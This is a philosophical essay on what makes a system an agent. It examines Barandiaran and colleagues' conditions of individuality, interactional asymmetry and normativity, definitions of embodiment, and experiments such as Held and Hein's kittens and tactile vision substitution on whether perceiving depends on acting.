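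Even a living cell can fail to qualify as an agent. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, mention bacteria that live inside other organisms, where everything they need is within reach and they never have to move. In 2005 Di Paolo introduced the term "adaptivity" for what a cell needs in an environment that provides less. An adaptive system is sensitive to changes that would make it break down, and it alters itself or its surroundings to avoid this.

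### Three conditions and five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for agency. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality). It must be the active source of what it does there (interactional asymmetry). It must also regulate what it does according to its own norms, which it can fail to meet (normativity), as when a bacterium fails to reach food. A planet doesn't meet this last condition because it can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

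They apply the conditions to five cases:

| | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

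The gas has no identity apart from the container that confines it. The kitten benefits from being warm, but its mother provides the warmth. The tremor comes from the person's own body but serves no norm of hers. These judgements apply only to particular interactions, because the formal definition counts a system as an agent only "for a particular coupling" with its environment. The person with the tremor is an agent when she picks up a cup, and the cell in the second row may be one when it swims.

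Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must be an individual that defines its own boundaries. What counts as part of an artefact, such as a clock, depends on the people who use it. If every agent's boundaries depended on an observer in this way, the observer would be an agent whose own boundaries depended on a second observer, and so on without end. But the regress ends as soon as one agent defines its own boundaries. A person could be that agent and could then decide what counts as part of a robot, so the argument doesn't show that the robot must define its own boundaries too.

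Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, finds a difficulty in the condition of normativity. Tomczyk accepts that an action can fail to help the agent, as long as it is the kind of movement that normally would. This makes it hard to distinguish a clumsy movement that misses its aim from a movement, such as a tremor, that never had one. An observer who sees a hand jerk past a cup may not be able to tell which it was. Barandiaran and colleagues would look for the answer in the organisation inside the person, consistent with their view that behaviour alone is weak evidence of agency.

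### The diver and the gliding bird

The condition that is hardest to state exactly is that an agent must be the source of what it does. One suggestion is that the source of a movement is whatever supplies the energy for it. This works for a fish swimming upstream and for a leaf drifting down. It fails for a gliding bird, which lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. The wind does most of the work, yet the bird is flying to where it wants to go. (Frankfurt's driver, coasting downhill with his foot off the brake, is a similar case.)

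One could instead identify the source statistically, by testing whether changes in the system predict later changes in its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues object with the case of someone who dives off a cliff into the sea. Once she is in the air, gravity and air resistance determine nearly everything that happens to her, just as they would if she had slipped. Diving is an action and slipping isn't, but the physical difference lies in a split second before the fall. A statistical measure would probably miss this difference without records of many nearly identical dives and falls.

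This objection is convincing against observational statistics but weaker against experiments. If the diver's leg muscles hadn't contracted, she would still be standing on the cliff, whereas a man blown off the edge by a gust of wind would have fallen anyway. An experiment that controlled the muscles from outside would distinguish the two cases without a large sample. Barandiaran and colleagues discuss only energy and statistical prediction as accounts of causation. They reject both and replace causation with a weaker notion that they call modulation.

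### Why coupling is not enough

A system and its environment are coupled when each influences the other. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as two equations and add a third for modulation:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. The first two equations give the rate at which each state changes, which depends on both states and on a set of background conditions, Q. The system can change some of these conditions, p. The third equation describes such a change, which depends on the system's state and happens over a limited time, T.

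Before the dive, the diver interacts with solid ground. Her muscles then change the conditions so that she interacts with the air. In a field, the same muscle movements would have produced a small hop, so the effect of an action also depends on the conditions in Q that the agent doesn't control.

A simpler example shows why the first two equations can't identify an agent. Suppose that a cell sits in a droplet of water of the same volume as the cell, and that sugar seeps through its membrane. If s is the concentration inside, e the concentration outside and p the permeability of the membrane, then

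ds/dt = p(e − s)

de/dt = p(s − e).

When the concentration is 1 inside (s) and 5 outside (e), and p is 0.1 per minute, the concentration inside rises by 0.4 a minute and the concentration outside falls by the same amount. Each side affects the other, so the two are coupled. But swapping s and e gives the same pair of equations, so nothing in them distinguishes the cell from the droplet.

Now suppose the cell closes nine tenths of the channels in its membrane when the concentration inside reaches 2. The concentration outside is then 4, and the inflow drops from 0.2 to 0.02 a minute. The cell has changed how easily sugar passes between it and the droplet, which the droplet can't do. This is interactional asymmetry, and the change is also adaptive if it protects the cell from bursting.

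However, we could equally treat the permeability as part of the cell's state, alongside the concentration inside. The first equation would then cover changes in permeability and the third would disappear, leaving two coupled systems. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints can't be rewritten as ordinary variables, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge. But they concede in their conclusions that what counts as modulation is often the modeller's choice. This seriously weakens a definition meant to identify agents without relying on an observer.

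The thermostat would probably pass this part of the definition, since switching on the boiler changes how the room gains and loses heat. It fails the definition as a whole because it doesn't maintain itself and its owner sets its norm. Self-maintenance is therefore the main requirement that excludes ordinary machines.

### What has to come back to the agent

Barandiaran and colleagues define a system's environment as the outside processes that can affect the system and that it affects in turn, which resembles Zahedi and Ay's *Umwelt*. This definition doesn't quite guarantee a return link, because a system may affect one aspect of a process and be affected by another, as in the porch lamp example.

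The requirement that modulation be adaptive comes closer to requiring that an agent perceive and act in the same space. A change in the interaction has to help maintain some of the processes that make up the system, so the action must affect the agent itself. Barandiaran and colleagues write that an agent must "benefit" or "suffer" from the consequences of its actions. In most organisms, some of those consequences also reach the senses. A bacterium that swims into richer water both detects and digests the extra sugar.

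The definition doesn't require this second effect. Imagine a cell whose only sensor responds to light, in a pond that turns slightly acidic every night. At dusk the cell makes its membrane less permeable, which keeps it alive until morning. The cell meets the definition because it modulates its interaction with the water in a way that maintains it. But changing its membrane doesn't affect the light, so it has no return link. It does have a relevance link, because darkness is a sign that the water will soon turn acidic.

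The definition seems to require feedback to the agent's own organisation but to leave open whether this feedback passes through its senses. One could object that the cell's action does affect its later observations, because a dead cell would make none. But by that standard, the fire sprinkler with the glass bulb would also have a return link, since bursting ends its observations.

In Di Paolo's description of a typical adaptive action, the agent senses that things are getting worse, responds, reverses the trend, and then stops. To stop at the right moment, it usually has to sense the reversal. The imaginary cell doesn't have to because it can rely on the sunrise, much as the heating controller with an outdoor sensor relies on the weather.

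### Robots, flocks and families of cats

The 2009 definition excludes nearly all robots, though most engineers call them agents. A robot vacuum cleaner's wheels and circuits don't depend on its activity, even though it seems to look after itself by returning to its dock when its battery runs low. If its owner left it switched off in a cupboard for a year, those parts would still be there. A bacterium that shut down its whole metabolism without special preparation would fall apart.

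Stapleton and Froese give two further reasons for excluding robots and software. Outsiders decide what belongs to such a system and judge whether its behaviour is successful. Stapleton and Froese wrote in 2015 that a group of software agents that together met the three conditions could in principle be built, but that nobody had done so.

In 2025 Barandiaran also objected that robots need people to design them and keep them in existence. The point about design is hard to reconcile with the formal definition. If a chemist assembled a protocell that then fed and repaired itself, it would meet every clause, since none mentions where the system came from. Robots' dependence on people to keep existing is a better reason, but it also needs qualification, because newborn kittens depend on others to survive.

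Barandiaran and colleagues describe their proposal as a definition of minimal agency and don't expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word, so an engineer can still call a vacuum cleaner an agent. They object to treating the vacuum cleaner as a model of what living things do, especially if its only norm is a score that somebody else has set for it to maximise.

Human behaviour poses the opposite problem, because much of it has little to do with staying alive. Tomczyk mentions writing a book, watching a film and voting in an election. The woman who makes a will to provide for her children does nothing for her own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that an agent's norms needn't come from its metabolism, and might come from habits or from a social identity that also needs upkeep. Making a will could then be part of remaining a good parent. This answer accounts for the example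 but makes the definition harder to test, because with enough ingenuity one could find some self-maintaining pattern behind almost any behaviour.

Groups are a better test because it isn't obvious in advance whether they are agents. Computer simulations produce convincing flocks from birds that follow three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' velocity and stay near the centre. Stapleton and Froese allow that such a flock might be an individual and that it probably counts as the source of its own movement, but they doubt that it has norms. The flock exists exactly when the birds follow the rules, with no intermediate state in which things could go better or worse for it, so it has nothing to regulate. An ant colony is a more plausible agent because its food stores and temperature can drift towards dangerous levels and the ants' behaviour brings them back.

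The cognitive scientist Fred Cummins, whose objection Tomczyk reports, uses the kitten to show that the result depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If we take the whole cat family as the system, the source of the warming is inside it, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. The definition's wording supports him, because it requires only that each process in the network depend on at least one other and enable at least one other. The processes inside the mother already do this, as do those inside the kitten, and her warmth joins the two sets into one network. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that autonomous systems can overlap, so they could count the mother and the family as two agents, but they would then have to give up the idea that a system's organisation determines a single boundary.

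Tomczyk goes further and argues that a person and the computer they are using can together form an agent. She concedes that the person is responsible for meeting the conditions for agency, so it is unclear what we gain by calling the pair an agent instead of calling the person an agent who has a computer.

### Habits that keep themselves going

Some researchers have since looked for self-maintenance in behaviour instead of metabolism. Woolford and Egbert (2022) describe a habit as a precarious structure of sensing and moving that sustains itself by recreating the conditions in which it is performed. Someone who always takes the same path across a field keeps the grass short there, which makes the path the obvious way to go next time. If she stops for a summer, the path may grow over and she may lose the habit.

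Researchers have studied such habits with a computer model called the Iterant Deformable Sensorimotor Medium. As a simulated robot moves about, the model stores combinations of sensor readings and motor commands, along with how they were changing. When the robot comes near a stored combination again, the model steers it to repeat the earlier change. Visiting a combination strengthens its record, and unused records fade. A pattern of behaviour therefore survives only if it leads the robot back to the situations that produce it.

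In this model, self-maintenance requires the robot's movements to affect its sensor readings. Otherwise, no pattern could bring about the readings it needs to continue. A robot could still repeat a movement every evening because darkness prompted it, but the sun would be reproducing the conditions, so the movement would not be a habit in Woolford and Egbert's sense.

Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applied the 2009 definition to this model. He argued that some of the simulated structures are autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them persist. These individuals are patterns in what the robot senses and does, and the robot's wheels and casing only support them. This may be as close as a machine can come to meeting the definition without a metabolism. The idea has an odd consequence for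 people, because a nail-biting habit maintains itself by being performed and so might succeed by its own norm while the person wants to be rid of it.

Egbert compared the patterns' adaptation with two ways bacteria find food. In one, receptors respond to a particular chemical whether or not the chemical benefits the bacterium. In the other, the bacterium responds to how well its metabolism is working. The swimming bacterium in the 2009 table uses the second. The first is harder to fit to the definition, because a mechanism that runs independently of the rest of the cell is more like a reflex. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify such behaviour, which is adaptive even though the organism as a whole doesn't regulate it.

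### What counts as a body

On the view described so far, a body is something an agent continually produces and has to keep intact. Stapleton and Froese use Di Paolo's term "deep embodiment" for this. Other researchers use "embodied" in much weaker senses, only some of which require an agent to sense and act in one physical place.

In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that artificial intelligence should start with physical machines connected to the real world through sensors and motors, and that a robot can often sense the world directly instead of keeping a model of it. One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part that drove the wheels would line Herbert up with a can and stop, without sending a message to the part that controlled the arm. The arm's controller detected when the wheels stopped turning and then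 began to reach, so one part of the robot responded to its observation of another.

In "Intelligence without Reason" (1991), Brooks explained embodiment as having a body and experiencing the world directly, so that the robot's actions immediately affect its own sensations. This combines reading 2, the shared place, with reading 5, the return link. He also distinguished having a body from being "situated", which means responding to the world as it currently is. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), his example of a system that has a body but is not situated is an industrial robot that sprays paint by repeating stored movements. An airline reservation system is situated without a body, since it responds to a constant stream of requests but encounters the world only through messages.

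In a 1995 paper, Randall Beer, who simulated walking insects, described an agent and its environment as dynamical systems, meaning systems whose present state determines how they change. In his equations, which are much like the two for coupled systems, the environment influences the agent through a sensory function, and the agent influences the environment through a motor function. The equations don't require either system to have a location. Beer regarded feedback through the environment as fundamental, but the equations alone don't guarantee it. For example, the shielded street lamp has both functions, since the sky affects its sensor and its light affects the pavement, but that light doesn't reach the sensor.

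Beer's insects also show that a system can act through a body without sensing the result. He used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that moved a leg, some with a sensor for the leg's angle and some without. Networks that had always had the sensor tended to stop stepping when he removed it. Those that had evolved without it generated their own rhythm and walked. A third group evolved with the sensor available only some of the time, and could walk with or without it.

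In 1999, Tom Quick and colleagues proposed that a system is embodied in an environment if some states of each can disturb the other. They intended the definition to cover software as well as bacteria, so it mentions neither matter nor place. It also covers a boulder in a stream, which diverts the water while the water wears it away. Like Beer's equations, the definition allows the two disturbances to be unrelated, so the shielded street lamp also counts as embodied. To require a return link, one would have to add that the system's disturbance of the environment affects how the environment disturbs the system.

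Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks in "Intelligence without Robots" (1993). He agreed that researchers should test complete agents in real environments, but argued that an operating system or a computer network is one, since it isn't simulated and changes unpredictably as other people use it. His software robots, or softbots, used some commands to gather information and others to make changes. A softbot that moves a file and then lists the folder's contents observes the result of its action, as does a present-day language model that runs commands and reads the output. The file's physical location makes no difference. Etzioni therefore kept Brooks's requirement that an agent observe the effects of its actions, but not the requirement that this happen in a physical place.

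Etzioni concluded that intelligence can be studied without a body. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, considered similar programs but concluded that they have all the embodiment they need. He counted a system as embodied if it is an autonomous agent "structurally coupled" to its environment, a phrase he took from Maturana and Varela. By this he meant that the system is built to sense the parts of its environment relevant to its needs and can act to meet those needs. His examples include Julia, a program that moved around a text-based online game and chatted with the players, and a thermostat, whose environment he described by temperature alone.

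Franklin's version includes the relevance link as well as the return link, because the system has to sense what matters to its needs. It also excludes programs that people use as tools. He compared both a payroll program and an expert system, which gives advice by applying rules taken from human specialists, to a hammer. When a carpenter uses a hammer, only the carpenter is acting.

| Who defines "embodied" | Must sensing and acting share a physical place? | Is a return link required? | Can software qualify? |
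|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beer | Not by the equations | Intended, but the equations don't guarantee it | The equations allow it |
| Quick and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Franklin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stapleton and Froese | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Only if it maintained itself |

Another of Franklin's programs, Sumpy, shows that a program can be structurally coupled to its environment without maintaining itself. Sumpy moved from folder to folder on a shared computer, compressing some files and backing up others, and went to sleep when the computer was busy. Franklin attributed drives to it, such as one to compress files when needed, and accepted that its designers had built them in. For Barandiaran and colleagues, drives that come entirely from a designer can't make Sumpy an agent.

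Sumpy might help to keep itself running, because compressing files makes the program less likely to crash from a full disk. Its behaviour would then affect both what it later senses and whether it is running to sense anything. But a crashed program is still stored on the disk, and someone can restart it. Whether this disqualifies Sumpy depends on whether we take it to be the stored code or the running process, which ends when the program crashes. Even the running process does not produce the processor, memory or electricity it needs.

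## Experiments on whether perceiving depends on acting

Brooks wanted a robot's actions to affect its own sensations immediately. Some psychologists and philosophers ask something similar of anything that perceives. They think a creature can see or feel its surroundings only if it knows how its own movements change what it senses. If agents must perceive, and a perceiver must have found out what its movements do to its senses, then an agent must have had a return link at some time. Burge would deny that agents must perceive, since he thought a paramecium could act without perceiving anything. Experiments can test whether a perceiver must have found out what its movements do to its senses.

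### The sensorimotor theory

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) describe seeing as a way of exploring the environment. They use the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for the rules by which sensations change as you move. When you turn your eyes, the image on the retina shifts and distorts, and when you blink, it disappears. Neither movement affects what you hear, but turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. O'Regan and Noë think these rules make seeing different from hearing, because nothing about a nerve signal in itself marks it as visual.

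They compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The lights and dials no longer make sense. But by pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which lights come from the cameras and which levers turn the vessel.

Other rules depend on the object. If you tilt a coin away from you by an angle θ, its apparent width shrinks to about cos θ of what it was, so at 60 degrees it looks half as wide as it is high. O'Regan and Noë mention a patient, born blind, who was surprised by this after doctors restored his sight. On their theory, seeing that a coin is round means having a practical grasp of how its appearance would change, and no image in the eye or brain has to be round.

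In the notation of the causal loop, such a rule is the probability p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_{t+1}) of the next observation, given the present one and the action. If this probability varies with the action, the system has a return link. O'Regan and Noë also require the system to be "tuned to" the rule. In their example, a missile's guidance system uses the fact that the target moves right in its sights when the missile turns left. A faulty system may receive the same pictures but not use them properly. For visual awareness, O'Regan and Noë also require a creature to use its mastery of such rules in thinking and planning. They doubt that a simple robot that plays ping-pong would have any visual experience.

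"Perceiving depends on acting" can mean at least three things:

- **Development:** acting helps a creature learn to perceive.
- **Ability:** a creature can perceive only while it is able to act.
- **Acting now:** a creature can perceive only while it is acting.

The claims have different implications for someone who becomes completely paralysed at forty. The ability claim implies that she stops perceiving when the paralysis sets in. Under the development claim, she can still perceive, because she learned to long ago. The acting-now claim implies that she stops perceiving, and that a healthy person also does while keeping still.

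It isn't obvious which of these claims O'Regan and Noë hold. In the main article they write that an animal that sees must be exploring its environment and "actively exercising its mastery" of the rules, which sounds like the claim that perceiving requires acting at the time. But in their reply to critics, published with the article, they deny that experience requires action. They write that a paralysed person could see if she had once had some control over her visual input, and that she only has to know how her movements would change it.

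This position doesn't exactly fit any of the three claims. Under it, past action is necessary, rather than just helpful as in the development claim, but the knowledge can remain after someone loses the ability to move. O'Regan and Noë illustrate the position with an example from the physicist Donald MacKay. Someone who holds a bottle without moving her hand gets very little sensation from it, but still feels that she is holding a bottle because she is ready for what would happen if her hand slid up to the neck. The reply is easier to defend than the article's wording, though it weakens the slogan that seeing is a way of acting.

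### Two kittens and one pair of legs

The most famous experiment on the development claim is Richard Held and Alan Hein's from 1963. They reared ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. For three hours a day they put each pair into a lit, striped enclosure, at opposite ends of a bar that turned around a post. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola. The carried kitten could move its legs, but this didn't move the gondola. The two saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten changed its view by walking.

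Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible under one side and a deep drop under the other. The walking kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve trials, while the carried kittens chose the two sides about equally often. After two days of running freely in a lit room, the carried kittens passed this test too.

These kittens may have failed because being carried had made them generally timid or slow to respond to what they saw. Hein and his colleagues tested this in 1970 by letting kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The same kitten later passed the tests with the first eye and failed with the second, which general timidity or slowness can't explain. In a later progress report, Hein added that kittens can't learn to guide their paws by sight before they have learned to guide their walking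 by sight.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the carried kittens had simply paid less attention. They gave kittens that couldn't walk something interesting to watch, toy cars racing around a track, and these kittens did learn to tell the deep side from the shallow one. The experiment showed that walking isn't necessary, but the kittens' own movements still changed what they saw, because they could turn their heads freely and often did.

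Both experiments tested whether kittens could use sight to guide their behaviour, so a kitten that failed might still have seen the drop without knowing what to do about it. Held and Hein's carried kittens had normal pupil reflexes and followed moving objects with their eyes, so they were not simply blind. The results are good evidence for a limited version of the development claim, that some control over what it sees helps a kitten learn to guide its movements by sight. They don't bear on the other two claims, because the carried kittens could move, and were moving, when they failed the test.

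### A camera felt through the back

In people, the main evidence comes from a device that Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built to let blind people use their skin in place of their eyes. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes a television camera connected to 400 vibrators in the back of a dental chair. The vibrators formed a square grid about ten inches across, and each buzzed when its part of the picture was bright. The group tested 25 people blind from birth, five who went blind later in childhood, and more than 50 sighted people in blindfolds, though not everyone did every task.

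In one task, the camera pointed at a circle, a square or a triangle, and the person in the chair had to say which it was.

| Camera | Did the experimenters correct mistakes? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | Near chance after 60 trials |
| Fixed | Yes | 60 per cent correct after 54 trials, in about 6 seconds |
| Controlled by the user | Yes | 100 per cent correct in the third set of 18 trials, in a second or less |

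Comparing the top and bottom rows would exaggerate the importance of moving the camera, because those rows also differ in whether people learned of their mistakes. But the bottom two rows still differ considerably.

Control of the camera also affected where things seemed to be. People described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. White and colleagues suggested that we attribute a sensation to a stable outside world if and only if it changes in step with our own movements of the sensor. This would support the acting-now claim, at least for locating objects outside the body.

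Their other results were less favourable to the idea that perceiving depends on acting. The researchers had at first assumed that users could hardly recognise any shapes with a fixed camera, but found that experienced users could. Six blind people judged whether a set of bars was vertical or horizontal, and six sighted people did the same from a screen. The two groups together made one mistake in 480 trials, and neither moved the camera much. Judging which edge of a tilted checkerboard was farther from the camera was harder. All the blind participants turned the camera back and forth to tell, and they were right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the sighted group.

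Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, accepts that control of the camera matters but explains why differently. The buzzing shows only where things are in relation to the camera. To locate them in relation to her own body, the user also has to know where the camera is pointing, which she does if she turns it herself. She also notices that the buzzing changes when the camera turns, which would be very strange if something were just pressing on her back. In both cases, moving the camera gives her information that she could in principle get in another way. For example, if the camera were attached to her head and an assistant turned her head for her, she would feel her neck turn.

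Joshua Siegle and William Warren (2010) attached a light sensor to each participant's index finger and a single vibrating motor to their back. The motor buzzed whenever the finger pointed at a lamp, and participants learned to judge the lamp's distance by sweeping an arm back and forth. Suppose the lamp is straight ahead of the finger, and the finger moves 30 centimetres sideways and then has to turn 14 degrees to point at the lamp again. The lamp is then 30 / tan 14°, or about 120 centimetres, from where the finger started. This calculation uses only the finger's position and angle, so it doesn't depend on who moved the arm.

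Briscoe finds the same pattern in research on prisms that shift everything a person sees to one side. In a 1958 experiment, Held and Hein found that people corrected for the shift if they moved a hand themselves while watching it, but not if an experimenter moved it. Later researchers found that people could adapt when someone else moved their hand, and even when they kept still, as long as the mismatch between where they saw the hand and where they felt it was obvious enough. People notice the mismatch more easily when they move the hand themselves, because they sense a limb's position more accurately when they are the ones moving it.

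This is good evidence about prisms but only indirect evidence about the camera, because Briscoe reports no experiment in which users of Bach-y-Rita's device knew where the camera was pointing but had no control over it. The device clearly supports the development claim, but the acting-now claim remains in doubt until somebody does that experiment. The device provides little evidence about the ability claim, because everyone in the chair could move.

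### Neurons that play Pong

In the kitten and camera experiments, the animal or person had many other ways of affecting what it sensed. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan et al., 2022) describes a much simpler system, a layer of living neurons connected to the video game Pong. Some cultures came from human stem cells and others from embryonic rodents. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the project, gives the size of each culture as about a million cells. Electrodes stimulated one region of the culture according to where the ball was, and a computer moved the paddle according to the activity in another region.

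If the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a short, regular burst of stimulation. If the paddle missed, the culture received several seconds of irregular stimulation before a new ball appeared. Kagan and colleagues relied on the free energy principle, the theory that living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable, so the irregular stimulation should work as a penalty. They report signs of learning within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions.

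The researchers then changed what followed a miss. In a "silent" condition, the electrodes stopped stimulating the culture for a while instead of delivering noise. In a "no-feedback" condition, the ball bounced back and the game continued as if the paddle had been there. Improvement over the session depended on the original arrangement. The silent condition is more relevant to the question about return links, because a miss still affected what the neurons received next. If silence was not enough for learning, a return link alone was not enough either, and the kind of feedback also mattered.

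In 2023, Fuat Balcı and many other researchers argued in a reply in the same journal, *Neuron*, that the results didn't justify words like "sentience" and "intelligence". Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. On that definition, a thermostat that learned how quickly a house warms up might be sentient, which is far from what most people mean. The cultures also still often missed the ball. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* later compared such cultures with machine-learning programs, but it used the same system, so it isn't an independent check.

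Even with these reservations, the experiment supports something like the development claim, since cultures got better at the game only when hits and misses had suitably different consequences. But they were learning to control a paddle, and the experiment doesn't show whether they perceived a ball in any sense beyond receiving signals about it. It therefore can't show that perceiving requires being able to act or currently acting.

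### A common code for seeing and doing

Perceiving and acting might also be connected inside the head. From 1990, the psychologist Wolfgang Prinz argued that people represent the events they perceive and the actions they plan in the same format. On his common-code theory, a plan to press a key on the left represents an event the person will be able to see and feel, a finger going down on the left, so the brain doesn't have to translate from a sensory format into a separate motor one. The theory applies reading 3 of "the same space" to people.

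The theory predicts that a plan and a perception affect each other when they share a feature. Jochen Müsseler and Bernhard Hommel tested this in 1997. Their participants prepared to press a left or a right key, and as they pressed it, an arrow appeared on a screen for a fraction of a second before a pattern covered it. The participants then reported, without time pressure, which way the arrow had pointed. They were less accurate when it pointed to the same side as the key. The common-code explanation is that planning a left press occupies the brain's code for "left", making it less available for seeing a left-pointing arrow.

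If people stored perceptions and plans in completely separate formats, it would be hard to explain why the direction of the key press mattered. But the shared code might be quite abstract. Perhaps both the key and the arrow made people think of the word "left", in which case the experiment shows less about how the brain controls movements than Prinz hoped.

The key press had no influence on which way the arrow pointed, so the effect did not depend on a return link between them. A common code and a return link are therefore separate. The experiment shows that people have some overlap between the formats for perceiving and acting, and that this overlap can hinder them, but it does not show that an agent needs a common code.

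### Perceiving without moving

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground and constitutionally incapable of any behaviour. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and they care a great deal about the weather. A Weather Watcher can see clouds coming and hope for sun. Strawson was arguing against the view that having a mind essentially consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways. But if his creatures are possible, the ability and acting-now claims are also false as claims about every possible perceiver.

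Because the Weather Watchers have never had any control over what they see, they are also a problem for the version of the theory in O'Regan and Noë's reply. A defender could answer that Strawson has assumed what he needed to show. We can easily imagine having a Weather Watcher's experiences, but we do so as people who have spent years turning our heads. A defender could also answer that the Weather Watchers do act in a way, since O'Regan and Noë are willing to count a shift of attention as action, and someone who cares about clouds presumably attends to one and then another. But O'Regan and Noë also regard the body's involvement as crucial to the sensory quality of experience, so this answer is awkward for them.

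Real paralysis provides better evidence about people. In 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare, a drug that blocks signals from nerves to muscles, while they kept him breathing artificially. Afterwards he could describe what had happened around him. This was a single case, and the subject was one of the experimenters, but the result fits what we know of patients who have woken during surgery under muscle relaxants. People who have already learned to perceive seem able to do so without acting or being able to move their bodies.

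Smith's experiment is not evidence against the development claim, because Smith had already been moving about for decades. Somebody who had never moved would be a better test, but the nearest cases usually leave some movement. In 1997, Iain Gilchrist and colleagues described a student who had been unable to move her eyes since birth but could still read well by moving her head in quick jumps, much as other people move their eyes. Her case shows that eye movements in particular aren't necessary, and perhaps also that people readily find a replacement.

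The strongest evidence for the acting-now claim comes from images that stay still on the retina. The eye normally trembles slightly even when we stare at one point. If an optical device cancels the effect of this movement, the image fades within seconds, but moving the picture brings it back. White and colleagues noted that researchers usually took the fading to mean that seeing a stable shape requires fine eye movements. The image's return suggests instead that vision requires the image to change, which moving clouds could cause even if the viewer did nothing.

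### Moving without feeling

A related question is whether people can still act without the sensations that movement normally produces. In 1982, John Rothwell and colleagues described a man who had lost most of the feeling in his hands and feet but kept nearly all his strength. With his eyes shut, he could touch his thumb to each finger in turn and draw shapes in the air. He could neither see nor feel what his hand was doing, unlike Anscombe's writer, who can feel the chalk when her eyes are closed.

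He couldn't keep it up for long. When he repeated a movement without looking, small errors accumulated until he was doing something else, and he had great trouble with buttons and pens. He could still drive his old car, but when he bought a new one he couldn't learn to drive it and went back to the old one. In his case, practised movements survived the loss of feedback much better than the ability to learn new ones. This is roughly what one would expect from Dretske's account of the bird and the butterfly.

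Ian Waterman, the subject of the neurologist Jonathan Cole's *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991), lost his sense of touch and of limb position below the neck at nineteen. His muscles still worked, but at first he could not control them. Over many months he taught himself to sit, stand and walk again by watching his limbs and concentrating on each movement. If the lights went out while he was standing, he was liable to fall. Sight had replaced the feedback he lost, so his case shows that people depend heavily on feedback to control their movements, but that no particular sense has to supply it.

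Neither man's case supports the view that every action requires the agent to sense its effects. Rothwell's patient drew a shape on purpose while his eyes were shut, and it would be odd to say that he became an agent only when he opened them and saw his hand.

### From animals to a definition

These experiments can show which connections between sensing and movement a particular animal relies on, and when. For mammals, the evidence suggests that controlling their own sensory input greatly helps them learn and correct mistakes, and that much of their perception and action survives if they lose that control after learning.

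These experiments can't show where agency stops, as a definition must, because they compare better and worse performance among creatures that we already count as agents. The carried kitten was worse at using its eyes than its partner, but it was just as much an agent. If it had never recovered, we would have concluded that some agents can't judge depth. Waterman, too, was still an agent in the dark.

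The theory of perception could instead supply a definition of an agent if agents must perceive and perceivers must once have sensed the effects of their own movements. The second condition may not hold, because even if every animal learns to perceive in this way, the learning may matter only for the knowledge it produces. O'Regan and Noë allow that a suitably complex robot with the right body could have visual experiences. Suppose such a robot spends a year learning how its camera image changes as it moves, and an engineer then copies everything it has learned into a second robot of the same design. When switched on, the second robot knows how its movements would change what it senses, although it has never moved.

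## Spaces built from movement and spaces that are not physical

The knowledge that the engineer copied into the second robot was about how its camera image would change if it moved. Some researchers think an agent's whole notion of space is knowledge of this kind. If so, "perceiving and acting in the same space" is ambiguous in another way, because the space could be the observer's or the agent's own.

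Someone watching a robot vacuum cleaner can say that it senses and acts in a room. But the robot only receives sensor readings and sends commands, and neither includes a location. Barandiaran and colleagues warn that for many agents the spatial structure may be only "in the eye of the observer". To find out whether the robot has a space of its own, we have to ask what in its readings and commands could count as one.

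### Movements that undo a change

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in 1895 that we learn about space because our own movements can undo some changes in what we sense. If a cup slides to the left, you can move to the left until it looks the way it did before. If the cup turns from white to red, no movement of yours will bring back the white. The first change is a displacement, and the second is a change of state.

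A creature could draw this distinction without already having a notion of space. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering space*, point out that it only has to notice two things: whether a sensory change came while it was issuing commands or while it was keeping still, and whether some command of its own could cancel the change. (Kevin O'Regan is also one of the two authors of the sensorimotor theory of perception.)

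The argument depends on a symmetry between our own movements and those of the objects around us. When the train at the next platform pulls out, it can look exactly as if your own train were leaving in the other direction. Laflaquière and colleagues think this symmetry is why we experience space as something we share with objects. Either we or an object can produce a displacement, and either can cancel one the other has produced. Colour isn't shared in this way, since normally nothing you can do to yourself has the same effect as the cup turning red.

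What the world is like also matters. Poincaré held that we would never have developed spatial perception if the world were not made mainly of rigid objects. In a world of drifting smoke, following a wisp would rarely restore an earlier view.

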